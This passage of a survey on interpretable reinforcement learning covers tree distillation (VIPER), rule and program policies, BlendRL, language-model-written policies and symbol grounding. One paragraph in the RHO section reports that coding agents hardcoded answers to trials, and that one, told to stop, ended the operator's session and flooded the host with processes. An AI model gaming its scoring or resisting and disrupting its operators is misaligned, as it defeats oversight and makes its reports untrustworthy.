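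Their algorithm considers only the state-action pairs on the best route found so far. It builds rules from these pairs at every level of generality, from "always go east" to "in row 2, go east" to rules for single cells, and gives each general rule the average value of the entries it covers. It then deletes any rule that contradicts a better rule with the same condition, any specific rule that scores no higher than a more general one, and most of the specific rules that repeat a general one. The remaining rules form a default with exceptions, and the agent acts by applying the most specific rule that fits its current cell.

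Q-learning needed about 196 episodes on average to settle on the best route in the first world and 219 in the second. The agent gained most if it switched to rules after about 15 percent of that time, or roughly 30 episodes. Rules let it act sensibly in cells it had hardly explored. If it switched earlier, the rules were often too general or wrong, especially in the world with the swamp. Both worlds suit the method because their solutions are short when written as rules. In a maze where the right direction changes from cell to cell, there might be almost as many exceptions as cells. Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner also leave open when an agent should give up its rules if the world changes.

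Extracted rules can also help test a policy. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (2026) describes LEGIBLE, a method that mines rules from a trained policy, generalises them using knowledge of the task, and makes the policy follow the general versions. For example, one might extend a rule for pits on the left to pits on the right. If the return then goes up, the policy had not learned the general rule.

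### VIPER: training a tree to imitate a network

Nobody can list the states of a video game as one can list the cells of a grid, so for larger networks researchers usually turn to distillation. The standard method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It repeats these steps:

1. Play some episodes and record the states. The teacher plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in every later one.
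2. Label each state with the action that the teacher would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample from the whole collection, with each state's chance of selection proportional to a weight.
5. Fit a new decision tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher never visits. If it trains only on states the teacher visits, it has no examples of how to recover. Having the tree play is an idea from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. In larger tests, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that students trained only on the teacher's states did worse than students trained with DAgger.

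VIPER's own contribution is the weight,

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return that the teacher can expect from state $s$, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action there. Consider two states in the game with the key, the door and the pit. In both, the agent has the key and can open the door on its third move, but in one of them it stands beside the pit.

| | Beside the pit | On open floor |
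|---|---|---|
| Value of the teacher's action | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Value of the worst action | −10 (into the pit) | 6.56 (a step the wrong way) |
| Weight | 18.1 | 1.54 |

A wrong step on open floor delays reaching the door by two moves, while a wrong step beside the pit ends the game. If the two states occur equally often in the collection, the state beside the pit will make up about 92 percent of the draws from this pair. The fitting algorithm will therefore tend to get that state right first, even in a small tree. The weight is only an upper limit on the loss from a mistake, because it assumes that the tree would choose the worst action.

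The weighting made trees much smaller. VIPER got a perfect score at Atari Pong with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not give the best possible trade-off between size and performance. VIPER also needs Q-values, which a teacher trained with policy gradients doesn't have. Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. The weight then measures how strongly the teacher prefers one action over another, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose.

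### What Bastani and colleagues proved about the trees

A decision tree over numerical features divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action or one simple formula to each box. If the physics of the task is also simple, a solver can check every state in a box at once. Bastani and colleagues used this method to verify several properties.

| Task | Property | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
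| Toy Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | The paddle never misses the ball | After a repair; the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | The pole stays up | First ten time steps; linear approximation of the physics |
| Cart-pole with a different teacher | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance | Polynomial approximation of the physics |
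| Atari Pong | Small changes in the state do not change the action | Checked around five states |

The toy Pong tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. The check took under five seconds. The original network did not make this mistake, so distillation must have introduced it, but nobody could rule out other mistakes in the network. A proof about the tree applies to the network only if the two always act alike, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree.

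Neither the cart-pole network nor its tree was stable, because the reward was only for keeping the pole from falling. To get the stability result, Bastani and colleagues replaced the network with a controller from classical control theory and distilled that into a tree.

### Agreement with the teacher and return

*Fidelity* in this literature usually means the share of states in which the student chooses the teacher's action. A student can have high fidelity and a low return, or the reverse. Bastani and colleagues give roughly this example. The teacher walks left down a corridor, turns off at a junction and collects 99 points. A policy that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the junction, but earns nothing. One that always walks right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet reaches a different reward worth 98.5 points.

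Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, gives a general limit on how much return a student can lose:

$$J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{student}} \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms, and $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement, weighted by how often the teacher visits each state. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a disagreement rate of 1 percent, the formula allows a loss of up to 200 points. But every return in such a task lies between −100 and 100, so the formula rules out nothing. Garrido-Merchán gets a tighter limit by adding up the return lost through each disagreement. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 states, this limit was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the formula's. Computing it requires an exact model of the task,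 which is rarely available outside small simulations.

Fidelity is also an unreliable guide to return in practice. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple statistical model agreed with its teacher 82.9 percent of the time on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. On another game, Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its teacher only 54.7 percent of the time but scored slightly higher. Return alone can't distinguish a tree like this, which plays well but describes its network poorly, from a faithful one.

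### What a small student can represent

A standard decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it represents some simple policies badly. Suppose an agent should brake whenever its speed exceeds its distance from the pit. On a graph of speed against distance, the boundary between braking and not braking is a diagonal line, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that for a slanted boundary the number of rules grows at least in proportion to $B^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $B$ is the number of intervals each feature is divided into. With ten intervals, this means on the order of 10 rules for two features and 100,000 for six.

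Trees from real tasks can get large. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot, and it scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the tests that led to one action, but can't work through a deep tree unaided. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) try to shrink such trees after distillation. They edit the tree, run the policy again, and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that the return has not dropped unacceptably.

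The broadest evaluation is by Kohler and colleagues, who distilled existing networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies. These were linear formulas, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees, and trees that can test weighted sums of features. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers rewrote the policies as Python programs without loops or hidden operations and measured their length in bytes.

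On classic control tasks such as cart-pole, the students almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even though the Atari students received lists of objects instead of pixels. Some fairly compact students solved Pong, whose state has 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, whose state has 180. The Seaquest result may partly reflect how few Atari students were trained, since only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games. No format was best on every task. A tree gave the best combination of size and return on Pong, while a small neural network did so on a lunar landing task. Kohler and colleagues don't report how often students chose the same actions as their teachers, so the students that matched their teachers' returns may have acted differently.

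A better vocabulary can close much of the gap. The test `speed > distance` replaces the whole staircase, and predicates about objects can do the same for grid worlds. Garrido-Merchán distilled a network that had learned to fetch a key and open a door on an 8 × 8 grid. The resulting nine-rule program, written in the logic language Prolog, also worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, with returns of 0.947 and 0.988. Decision trees that tested the agent's coordinates did equally well on the original grid but had returns of zero on the others.

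However, the designer gave the program a predicate that finds the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal and returns the next step, so the nine rules only have to choose the destination. On control tasks with no objects to relate, Garrido-Merchán's rules received less reward than VIPER's trees, and on cart-pole they did worse in all fifteen runs.

### Errors that come from the teacher

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's faults. If a Pong network follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a tree with the right features will learn to do the same. VIPER's weights don't correct this, because they come from the teacher's estimates of what each action is worth. If those estimates wrongly rate a state as harmless, the state gets a low weight.

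To correct such errors, the student needs information from the task itself. After distillation, Garrido-Merchán's method tries adding, deleting or reordering rules, and keeps an edit only if it increases the exact return. On the task with 16,944 states, the edited programs reached the best possible return in every run. When he stopped the teachers' training early, the programs beat their teachers in all fifteen runs. But each edit can make the program a less accurate account of the network. The final program is a separate policy whose rules were selected by their return, and the network served mainly as a starting point for the search.

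## Policies written as logical rules or programs

Researchers can train rules or programs on reward from the start, instead of extracting them from a finished network. This is difficult because rules are discrete. A condition is either in a rule or not, so an algorithm can't improve a rule through thousands of tiny adjustments, as it does with a network's weights. Some researchers address this by attaching adjustable numbers to the rules, and others search through many candidate programs.

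### Relations instead of states

In the blocks world, a standard test problem in AI, an agent moves one block at a time until, for example, block a is on block b. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in almost 59 million, so a Q-table quickly becomes impractical. The table would also be useless if the goal changed to putting c on d. Relational reinforcement learning, which Luc De Raedt and others developed in the late 1990s, describes states, actions and Q-values by relations between objects. An agent can then learn that moving X onto Y has a high Q-value if both blocks are clear and the goal is to have X on Y. Because the variables X and Y can stand for any blocks, the same knowledge applies to new goals and taller stacks.

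These early learners were given their facts, but in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) tried to extract them from pixels. In their game, a plus sign moves around a screen, gaining a point for each cross it touches and losing one for each circle. A small network, pre-trained on 5,000 random screens, finds the objects and sorts them into types. A tracking step matches objects between frames, on the assumption that they rarely jump or change type. The agent then keeps one small Q-table for each pair of object types, in which the state is the position of one object relative to the other. To choose a move, it adds up the Q-values for all the nearby objects.

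Suppose a circle lies directly above the agent and a cross lies directly above the circle. With a discount factor of 0.9, going up is worth −1 for the circle and 0.9 for the cross, a total of −0.1. Going left is worth 0 for the circle and 0.73 for the cross, which the agent can then reach in three more moves. So the agent goes left and around the circle, even if it has never seen this arrangement.

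When every game had a new random layout, about 70 percent of the objects the agent collected were crosses. A deep Q-network like the one Mnih and colleagues introduced managed about 50 percent, no better than chance. The symbolic agent also reached about 70 percent on random layouts after training only on a fixed one. On the fixed layout, however, the network learned a diagonal path that avoided every circle and collected only crosses, while the symbolic agent stayed at 70 percent because it considered only nearby objects and could get stuck among circles. Training lasted at most 100,000 moves, which is little for a deep network, and Garnelo and colleagues accept that the network might eventually have learned the random version by training on it. Their result is mainly about speed of learning, and their agent learned fast partly because they had built in the assumption that distant objects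 don't matter.

### Rules trained by gradient

The agent of Garnelo and colleagues uses symbols for its state, but its policy is still a set of tables. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that consists of rules. For each action, a small network outputs the probability that each possible condition belongs in the rule for that action. The system, DERRL, samples a set of rules, plays with them, and uses the return to adjust the probabilities by policy gradient. In the blocks world it learned two rules:

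`move(X,Y) ← top(X), on(X,Z), isFloor(Y)`

`move(X,Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X,Y)`

The first rule moves a clear block to the floor. The second moves X onto Y if both are clear and the goal is to have X on Y. Different variables must stand for different things, so the first rule never applies to a block already on the floor.

During training, rules have to apply to varying degrees. If a rule has two conditions with weights of 0.8 and 0.7, and both are true, its score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. If either condition is false, the score is 0. Softmax turns the rules' scores into action probabilities, so two actions with scores of 0.5 and 0 get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Every step is a smooth or nearly smooth function of the weights, so training can increase the weights of the conditions that led to a good return.

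Hazra and De Raedt trained DERRL on three blocks and a single goal, then changed the task. They compared it with two kinds of neural network and with NLRL, an earlier method that gives a weight to every possible rule with two conditions. The table gives average returns. Random play earns about −0.2, and the best possible return is just under 1.

| Blocks world | DERRL | NLRL | Graph network | Plain network |
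|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New goal | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| More blocks | 0.92 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| More stacks | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The networks did no better than random play on a new goal, but they had trained on only one goal, so they could not have learned how behaviour should depend on the goal. DERRL's rules contain variables and no block names, so they apply to every block in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that this constraint is useful when it fits the task, but weaker evidence that networks can't learn the same thing, because a network trained on many goals might have done much better.

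Anyone who knows the task can also see from the rules why NLRL did worse. One of its rules, `move(X,Y) ← top(X), goal_on(X,Y)`, doesn't check that Y is clear, so it fails when b is underneath a.

### One weighted rule, step by step

Blocks are either on top of each other or not, but in a video game "near" and "left of" can be matters of degree too. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, use rules of this kind for Atari games. In one of them, Kangaroo, the player has to climb ladders to rescue a joey while monkeys throw coconuts. After training, one of the rules was roughly this:

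`0.74: go_right ← left_of(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)`

The agent first replaces `ladder` with each ladder on the screen. For each one, a valuation function turns the positions of the objects into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A simple choice for `left_of` is an S-shaped function of the horizontal distance, so that it is 0.5 if the player is level with the ladder and approaches 1 as the ladder gets further away to the right. Suppose that `left_of` is 0.8 and `same_floor` is 0.9. The agent multiplies these values to find out how far the whole condition holds, then multiplies the result by the weight of the rule:

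$$0.74 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.53$$

If there are several ladders, or several rules for going right, the agent combines their scores with a smooth approximation of the maximum. A second ladder with a score of 0.10 would hardly change the combined score. Deriving conclusions from facts and rules is called *forward reasoning*, and here it is *differentiable* because one can calculate how much each weight affects the result. In this example, increasing the weight by 0.01 increases the score by 0.0072. If going right leads to a good return, training increases the weight. A rule whose conditions were entirely false gets no credit, because its score would have been zero whatever its weight.

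Now suppose a rule for climbing has a weight of 0.73 and its conditions hold to degree 0.27, which gives it a score of 0.20. With only these two rules, softmax gives a probability of 0.58 for going right and 0.42 for climbing. A person can read the rules, but the policy converts their scores into action probabilities instead of simply applying whichever rule is true.

NUDGE, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, builds a policy entirely from weighted rules. It uses a trained network to guide the search for good rules, but a person still has to supply the predicates and the valuation functions. According to Shindo and colleagues, these rules work well for navigation but can't easily express subtle movements such as lining up a shot.

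### BlendRL: mixing rules with a network

BlendRL therefore runs two policies at once. A neural policy works from pixels and a logic policy works from a list of objects, and the agent draws its action from a mixture of the two:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

The number β depends on the state, and in the main version it is also computed from weighted rules. In Kangaroo, control shifts to the network when a monkey or coconut is nearby and to the rules when nothing is nearby. Suppose that a monkey is close, β is 0.8, and the rules give the probabilities calculated above.

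| Action | Neural policy | Logic policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Climb | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Punch | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The agent will probably punch, although no rule includes punching. The two policies and the blending rules are trained together on the same reward. An extra term in the training objective favors values of β near 0.5, because the agent might otherwise stop using one of the policies.

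Shindo and colleagues tested BlendRL on three games. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. PPO is a policy-gradient method that trains a network alone, and BlendRL also trains with a version of it.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| Deep Q-network | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| NUDGE | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
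| BlendRL | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to collect divers, shoot sharks and surface for oxygen. The player loses points for surfacing without a diver, so PPO learned to shoot sharks until its oxygen ran out. BlendRL used its rules to collect divers and surface, and its network to shoot. The researchers also tested both on three modified games, with the enemies or barrels removed and, in one case, the ladders moved. PPO scored zero on all three, while BlendRL averaged between 113 and 263 points, though with a spread of more than 100 points in each game.

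These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using symbols, because BlendRL started with good advice about how to play, while PPO had to discover everything from reward. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the rules, but the instructions that Shindo and colleagues gave it for Kangaroo already stated them in English, including the one about going right to reach a ladder. An experiment could separate the effect of the advice from that of the symbols by giving a network the same advice in another form, such as extra reward for approaching ladders. The researchers did deliberately leave out that the player can punch monkeys, shoot sharks and jump over barrels, so BlendRL's network had to learn those skills itself.

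### Searching for programs

A rule responds to the current state, while a program can also contain loops and store a record of its past actions. Researchers searching for a *programmatic policy* first define a language with a *grammar*, a list of the ways to build a valid program. One such language controls Karel, a robot in a grid world that can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. The language has `if`, `while` and `repeat`, five tests such as `frontIsClear`, and five actions. A simple program is `if markersPresent: pickMarker; move`.

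Even this small language allows too many programs to try them all. An if-statement with five possible tests and five possible actions for each branch can be written in 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways, so a sequence of four such statements can be written in about 244 million ways. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to narrow the search.

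Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), from 2018, uses a trained network to guide its search for a program. It enumerates program structures and fits the constants in each one to imitate the network's actions. It then selects the candidate with the highest return and improves it with a local search that rewards both return and agreement with the network. Like VIPER, it uses DAgger to collect training states. A later method, PROPEL, also keeps the network close to what a program can express.

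NDPS learned to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One of the programs in its language amounts to this:

`if abs(track_position) < 0.001 then control(rpm, 0.44) else control(rpm, 0.40)`

Here `control` stands for a formula that engineers have long used to hold a quantity at a target. It is a weighted sum of the current gap from the target, the accumulated past gaps, and the latest change in the gap, with weights of 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 respectively. A reader can see from the program that the car aims for a higher engine speed when it is exactly in the middle of the track, but can't tell whether a weight of 48.79 makes it accelerate smoothly or in jerks.

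LEAPS (2021) searches for Karel programs in a space of vectors. It generates many random programs from the grammar and trains a network to convert programs into vectors and back, so that programs that behave alike have similar vectors. For a new task, it decodes a batch of vectors into programs, runs them, and draws the next batch from around the vectors whose programs performed best. Small changes to a vector tend to alter the program's behaviour more gradually than small changes to the program's text, which can alter it completely.

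State-machine policies (2020) suit tasks with repeated stages. To get out of a tight parking space, a car might drive forwards to the left until it is less than 0.30 from the car in front, then backwards to the right until it is close to the car behind, and repeat until it is clear. Each stage is a *mode* with a fixed action, and simple tests on distances and angles trigger the switch to the next mode. During training, a teacher searches for good sequences of actions that a state machine could produce, and the state machine learns to reproduce them.

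### Programs written by language models

A language model can write plausible Python programs from a description of a task, which removes the need for a small special-purpose language. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) combines this ability with evolutionary search. Its policies are whole code repositories, with separate files for recognising objects, planning grasps, moving the arm and recovering from errors. In each round, the algorithm picks a repository from its pool and gives it to a coding agent, along with a report on what went wrong. The agent edits the files and tests them in a simulator. The new version joins the pool only if it earns more reward than its parent on a small sample of tasks (or, in some runs, at least as much). The pool keeps versions that are best at particular tasks even if they are mediocre overall, since their descendants may turn out to be the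 best.

The finished program runs without further calls to a language model. On seven simulated tasks for robot arms, it succeeded in 490 of 700 trials, or 70.0 percent. The previous best system, CaP-Agent0, scored 68.3 percent, but it called a language model up to 66 times per trial to correct its code, and it scored 24 percent when limited to one attempt. The success of RHO's program varied widely by task. It lifted a cube in 98 of 100 trials but fitted a nut in only one. The search had used 70 of the 700 trials, and the final program also succeeded in 70 percent of those (49), so there is no sign that it had memorised them.

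Elmaaroufi and colleagues then tested programs from a separate run on tasks with rearranged objects or changed instructions. The programs succeeded 45.0 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for CaP-Agent0 and 12.8 percent for π0.5, a neural network that controls robots directly. RHO and CaP-Agent0 used the same basic functions for seeing and moving, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. RHO's programs call neural networks to recognise objects and plan grasps, so the comparison with π0.5 is not between code and neural networks.

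The format of the program also mattered. With the same language model, a repository of several files scored 70.0 percent and a single file scored 63.9 percent. A smaller model scored 35.0 percent when it could write any code and 18.1 percent when it had to write a state machine. State machines are probably the easiest of these formats to read, so a designer who insists on one may get a policy that performs worse. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call RHO's repositories highly interpretable, but they did not test whether people could predict what the programs would do.

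A coding agent can misbehave even when its task is to write a policy that people can read. In preliminary runs, some agents cheated by writing the answers to individual trials into the code. When the researchers told one agent to stop, it instead ended the operator's remote session and flooded the host computer with processes. The researchers then isolated the agents from the scoring system.

*HuGo* (Choi, Ye et al., 2026) applies the idea to a humanoid robot. An existing neural controller keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints. A language model writes a program that sends this controller commands at least ten times a second, specifying where to walk, where to put each hand and how high to hold the body. The model receives a description of the task and of the available measurements and commands, but no example programs or library of skills. For pressing a button, it might write code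 that switches from approaching to aligning to pressing.

The first version often fails. HuGo runs it from 100 starting positions and picks a failure. The language model writes code to analyse that run, looks at selected video frames, diagnoses the problem and proposes a small change. HuGo keeps the change only if the success rate goes up. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural policy by reinforcement learning, with the same measurements, commands and body controller, and a hand-designed reward for each task.

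| Task | Success of neural policy | Success of HuGo's program |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under low gates | 11.3% | 100% |
| Pass through narrow gates | 0% | 96.2% |
| Press a button | 7.3% | 80.0% |
| Push a box to a target | 1.7% | 89.3% |
| Lift a box | 0% | 75.9% |

The comparison controls for the robot and for what each policy can observe and command, but not for prior knowledge or selection. The language model had already learned a lot about boxes and buttons, and each of HuGo's figures is for the best of ten programs, while the neural figures are averages over three training runs. Averaged across tasks and body controllers, a single HuGo program succeeded 43.9 percent of the time and the best of ten succeeded 79.1 percent. Still, ten programs cost about $11 and took a few hours, while one run of reinforcement learning took more than two days.

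Some programs also worked on a real robot. The best button-pressing program succeeded in 14 of 15 trials, but another program's success rate fell from 90 percent in simulation to 20 percent on the robot. Choi and colleagues then ran the same refinement process on the real robot. The language model detected that the hand was stopping a few centimetres short and added a margin to the target position. After further changes, the program succeeded in nine of ten trials.

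The model was worse at diagnosing collisions. With a less accurate body controller, the robot's hands kept knocking the box off its stand as they moved in to lift it. The language model detected that the box had fallen but didn't identify the path of the arms as the cause, and success stayed at 24.9 percent. The programming language could already express the right solution, and success rose to 72.3 percent when the researchers added a short hint about geometry.

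### Whether programs generalise better

Many papers on programmatic policies report that programs handle situations outside their training better than neural networks do. Rajabpour and colleagues, who work on programmatic policies, re-examined this claim on three common benchmarks. They suspected that earlier comparisons had given programs and networks different information, or had trained networks to take risks that programs couldn't take.

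The first benchmark is TORCS. In the original experiments, networks drove faster than NDPS programs on their training tracks but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues thought that the speed might be the problem. The reward at each moment was

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. (This β has nothing to do with BlendRL's.) Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 makes speed less attractive relative to staying in the middle. Of 30 networks trained this way on one track, 13 learned to complete it. Ten of those 13 also completed the first new track and nine completed the second. On a harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four completed both new tracks.

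Networks can therefore generalise in TORCS when the reward favours caution, but they aren't reliable, since most of them never learned the training track. The researchers did not train programs on the new reward. They conjecture that faster programs, if the search found them, would also crash on new tracks, but they did not test this. On the harder training track, the cautious networks averaged 2 minutes 24 seconds per lap, faster than the programs' 2 minutes 38 seconds, and still completed the new tracks. This counts against the idea that programs generalise simply because they drive slowly, and suggests that a suitable reward can make a policy robust without making it slower than a program.

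The original experiments in Karel compared LEAPS with a network that received the whole grid and with an LSTM, a network with memory, that received only nearby cells. Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a simple network the nearby cells and its own last action. The last action helps because the nearby cells can look the same whether the agent is going up a staircase or coming down. All the policies were trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids, and the table gives their returns on 100 × 100 grids, where 1.00 is perfect.

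| Task | LEAPS program | Network with whole grid | LSTM | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The strongest evidence against the claim is that the simple network matched or beat the programs on every task, without any symbolic structure in its policy. The comparison controls for what the agent can see, apart from the last action. Limited vision isn't enough on its own, because the LSTM had it too and often failed even on the small grids. Part of the advantage of Karel programs seems to come from the fact that they can only refer to nearby cells, which prevents a policy from depending on the size of the grid. The nine-rule program that Garrido-Merchán extracted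 for the key-and-door task may have benefited in a similar way, since its predicate for the next step on the shortest path works on a grid of any size.

The results on the parking task partly favor programs. The policies were trained with gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 between the parked cars and were then tested on gaps of 11.0 to 12.0. The success rate of state-machine policies fell from 26 to 16 percent, and that of deep Q-networks fell from 86 to 18 percent. Programs lost much less of their performance, but they started from a much lower success rate, and the networks were still slightly ahead on the harder task. However, two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 of the harder starting positions, while none of the 15 networks did. If someone can test many policies and keep the best, those two programs are more useful than a network that sometimes succeeds. But only two of the 30 programs did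 this well, and Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that both kinds of policy struggle on this task.

They argue that better benchmarks would require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to explore. In their example, the agent must get through a maze with few walls, where following the wall on its right doesn't work. A language model, guided by an evolutionary search, wrote a program that scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 mazes, while a network with a memory scored about 0.1 on both. The program was *breadth-first search*, a standard algorithm that explores all the cells one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on.

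This comparison is much less fair than the one in Karel. Breadth-first search jumps between cells that may be far apart, whereas a robot would have to walk back to each one. The language model's training data also almost certainly included the algorithm many times. And the network failed to learn even the small mazes, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have generalised if it had learned them. A fairer test would make both policies walk from cell to cell and give the network the same external list to write to, so that any remaining difference came from the form of the policy.

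## How a symbol gets its meaning from experience

The rules in BlendRL are readable partly because people wrote the valuation functions behind them, such as the one that computes the degree to which `left_of(player, ladder)` is true for two positions on the screen. If an agent has to learn these functions as well, the one named `left_of` may have little to do with whether one object is left of another, because training on reward favours whatever function helps the agent score.

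### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He starts from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which Searle answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. Searle's answers could be perfect even though he understands none of them.

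Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by using what they know about the world and about what people write, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is like a person with no first language, who could not learn Chinese this way.

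Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program contains the rule `left_of(X,Y) ← right_of(Y,X)`, which correctly relates the two predicates. The rule would still be correct if someone swapped their names, so it doesn't determine which of them means "left".

Harnad proposed building meaning from perception. A person can tell two horses apart by comparing the images they cast on the eye. To recognise both as horses, the person needs a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" is the name for whatever passes the filter. If "stripes" has a filter too, "zebra" can be defined in words as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that definition. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the filters. His behavioural test for grounded symbols is whether the system can discriminate,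 identify and describe the things they refer to.

A learned valuation function is roughly this kind of filter. But Harnad's networks learn from feedback that gives the correct name for each image, whereas a reinforcement learner gets only a reward.

### Why reward leaves meaning open

Let $v$ stand for an agent's valuation functions and $w$ for the weights of its rules. Together they produce a policy $\pi_{w,v}$, and the expected return $J$ depends on them only through that policy. Therefore

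$$\pi_{w,v}=\pi_{w',v'}\quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\pi_{w,v})=J(\pi_{w',v'})$$

Two sets of meanings earn the same return if they lead to the same actions in every state the agent reaches, even if the actions would differ in other states. More training on that return can't show which set is the intended one.

Suppose that the game with the key, the door and the pit takes place in a corridor of four cells. The pit is in cell 1, the agent stands in cell 2 with the key, and the door is in cell 4. A designer has fixed two rules:

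`move_right ← left_of(player, door)`

`move_left ← right_of(player, door)`

With the correct meanings, the agent opens the door on its second move, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the meanings of `left_of` and `right_of` are swapped, the agent steps into the pit at once and gets −10. The correct meanings earn more reward here, but only because the rules are fixed.

Now suppose that the agent also learns how much weight to give each of four possible rules. The table shows two results of training.

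| Rule | Weight with correct meanings | Weight with swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| `move_right ← left_of(player, door)` | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `move_right ← right_of(player, door)` | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| `move_left ← right_of(player, door)` | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `move_left ← left_of(player, door)` | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In cell 2, the correct `left_of` is 1 and the correct `right_of` is 0, so moving right scores 0.9 and moving left scores 0.1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. With swapped meanings, `left_of` is 0 and `right_of` is 1, but the weights are swapped too, so the scores and probabilities are the same. The two agents behave identically in every cell and earn the same return. Yet one of the swapped agent's strongest rules, read literally, is to move right when it is to the right of the door.

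A symbol can also acquire the wrong meaning because training is too uniform. If the door is always in cell 4, `left_of(player, door)` might come to mean "the player is in cells 1 to 3". Moving the door between episodes would correct this mistake but not the swap, which works wherever the door is.

Reward rules out many meanings. For example, a `left_of` that had the same value in every cell would not help the agent find the door. How many meanings remain depends on the rules, the variety of situations in training, and any information the agent gets besides reward.

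### Reasoning shortcuts

The same problem affects networks that learn from correct answers instead of rewards. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a case where a system gives accurate outputs that comply with its rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly. The paper mainly concerns systems in which a neural network detects concepts in an input and fixed rules derive the output from them, and training usually corrects only the output.

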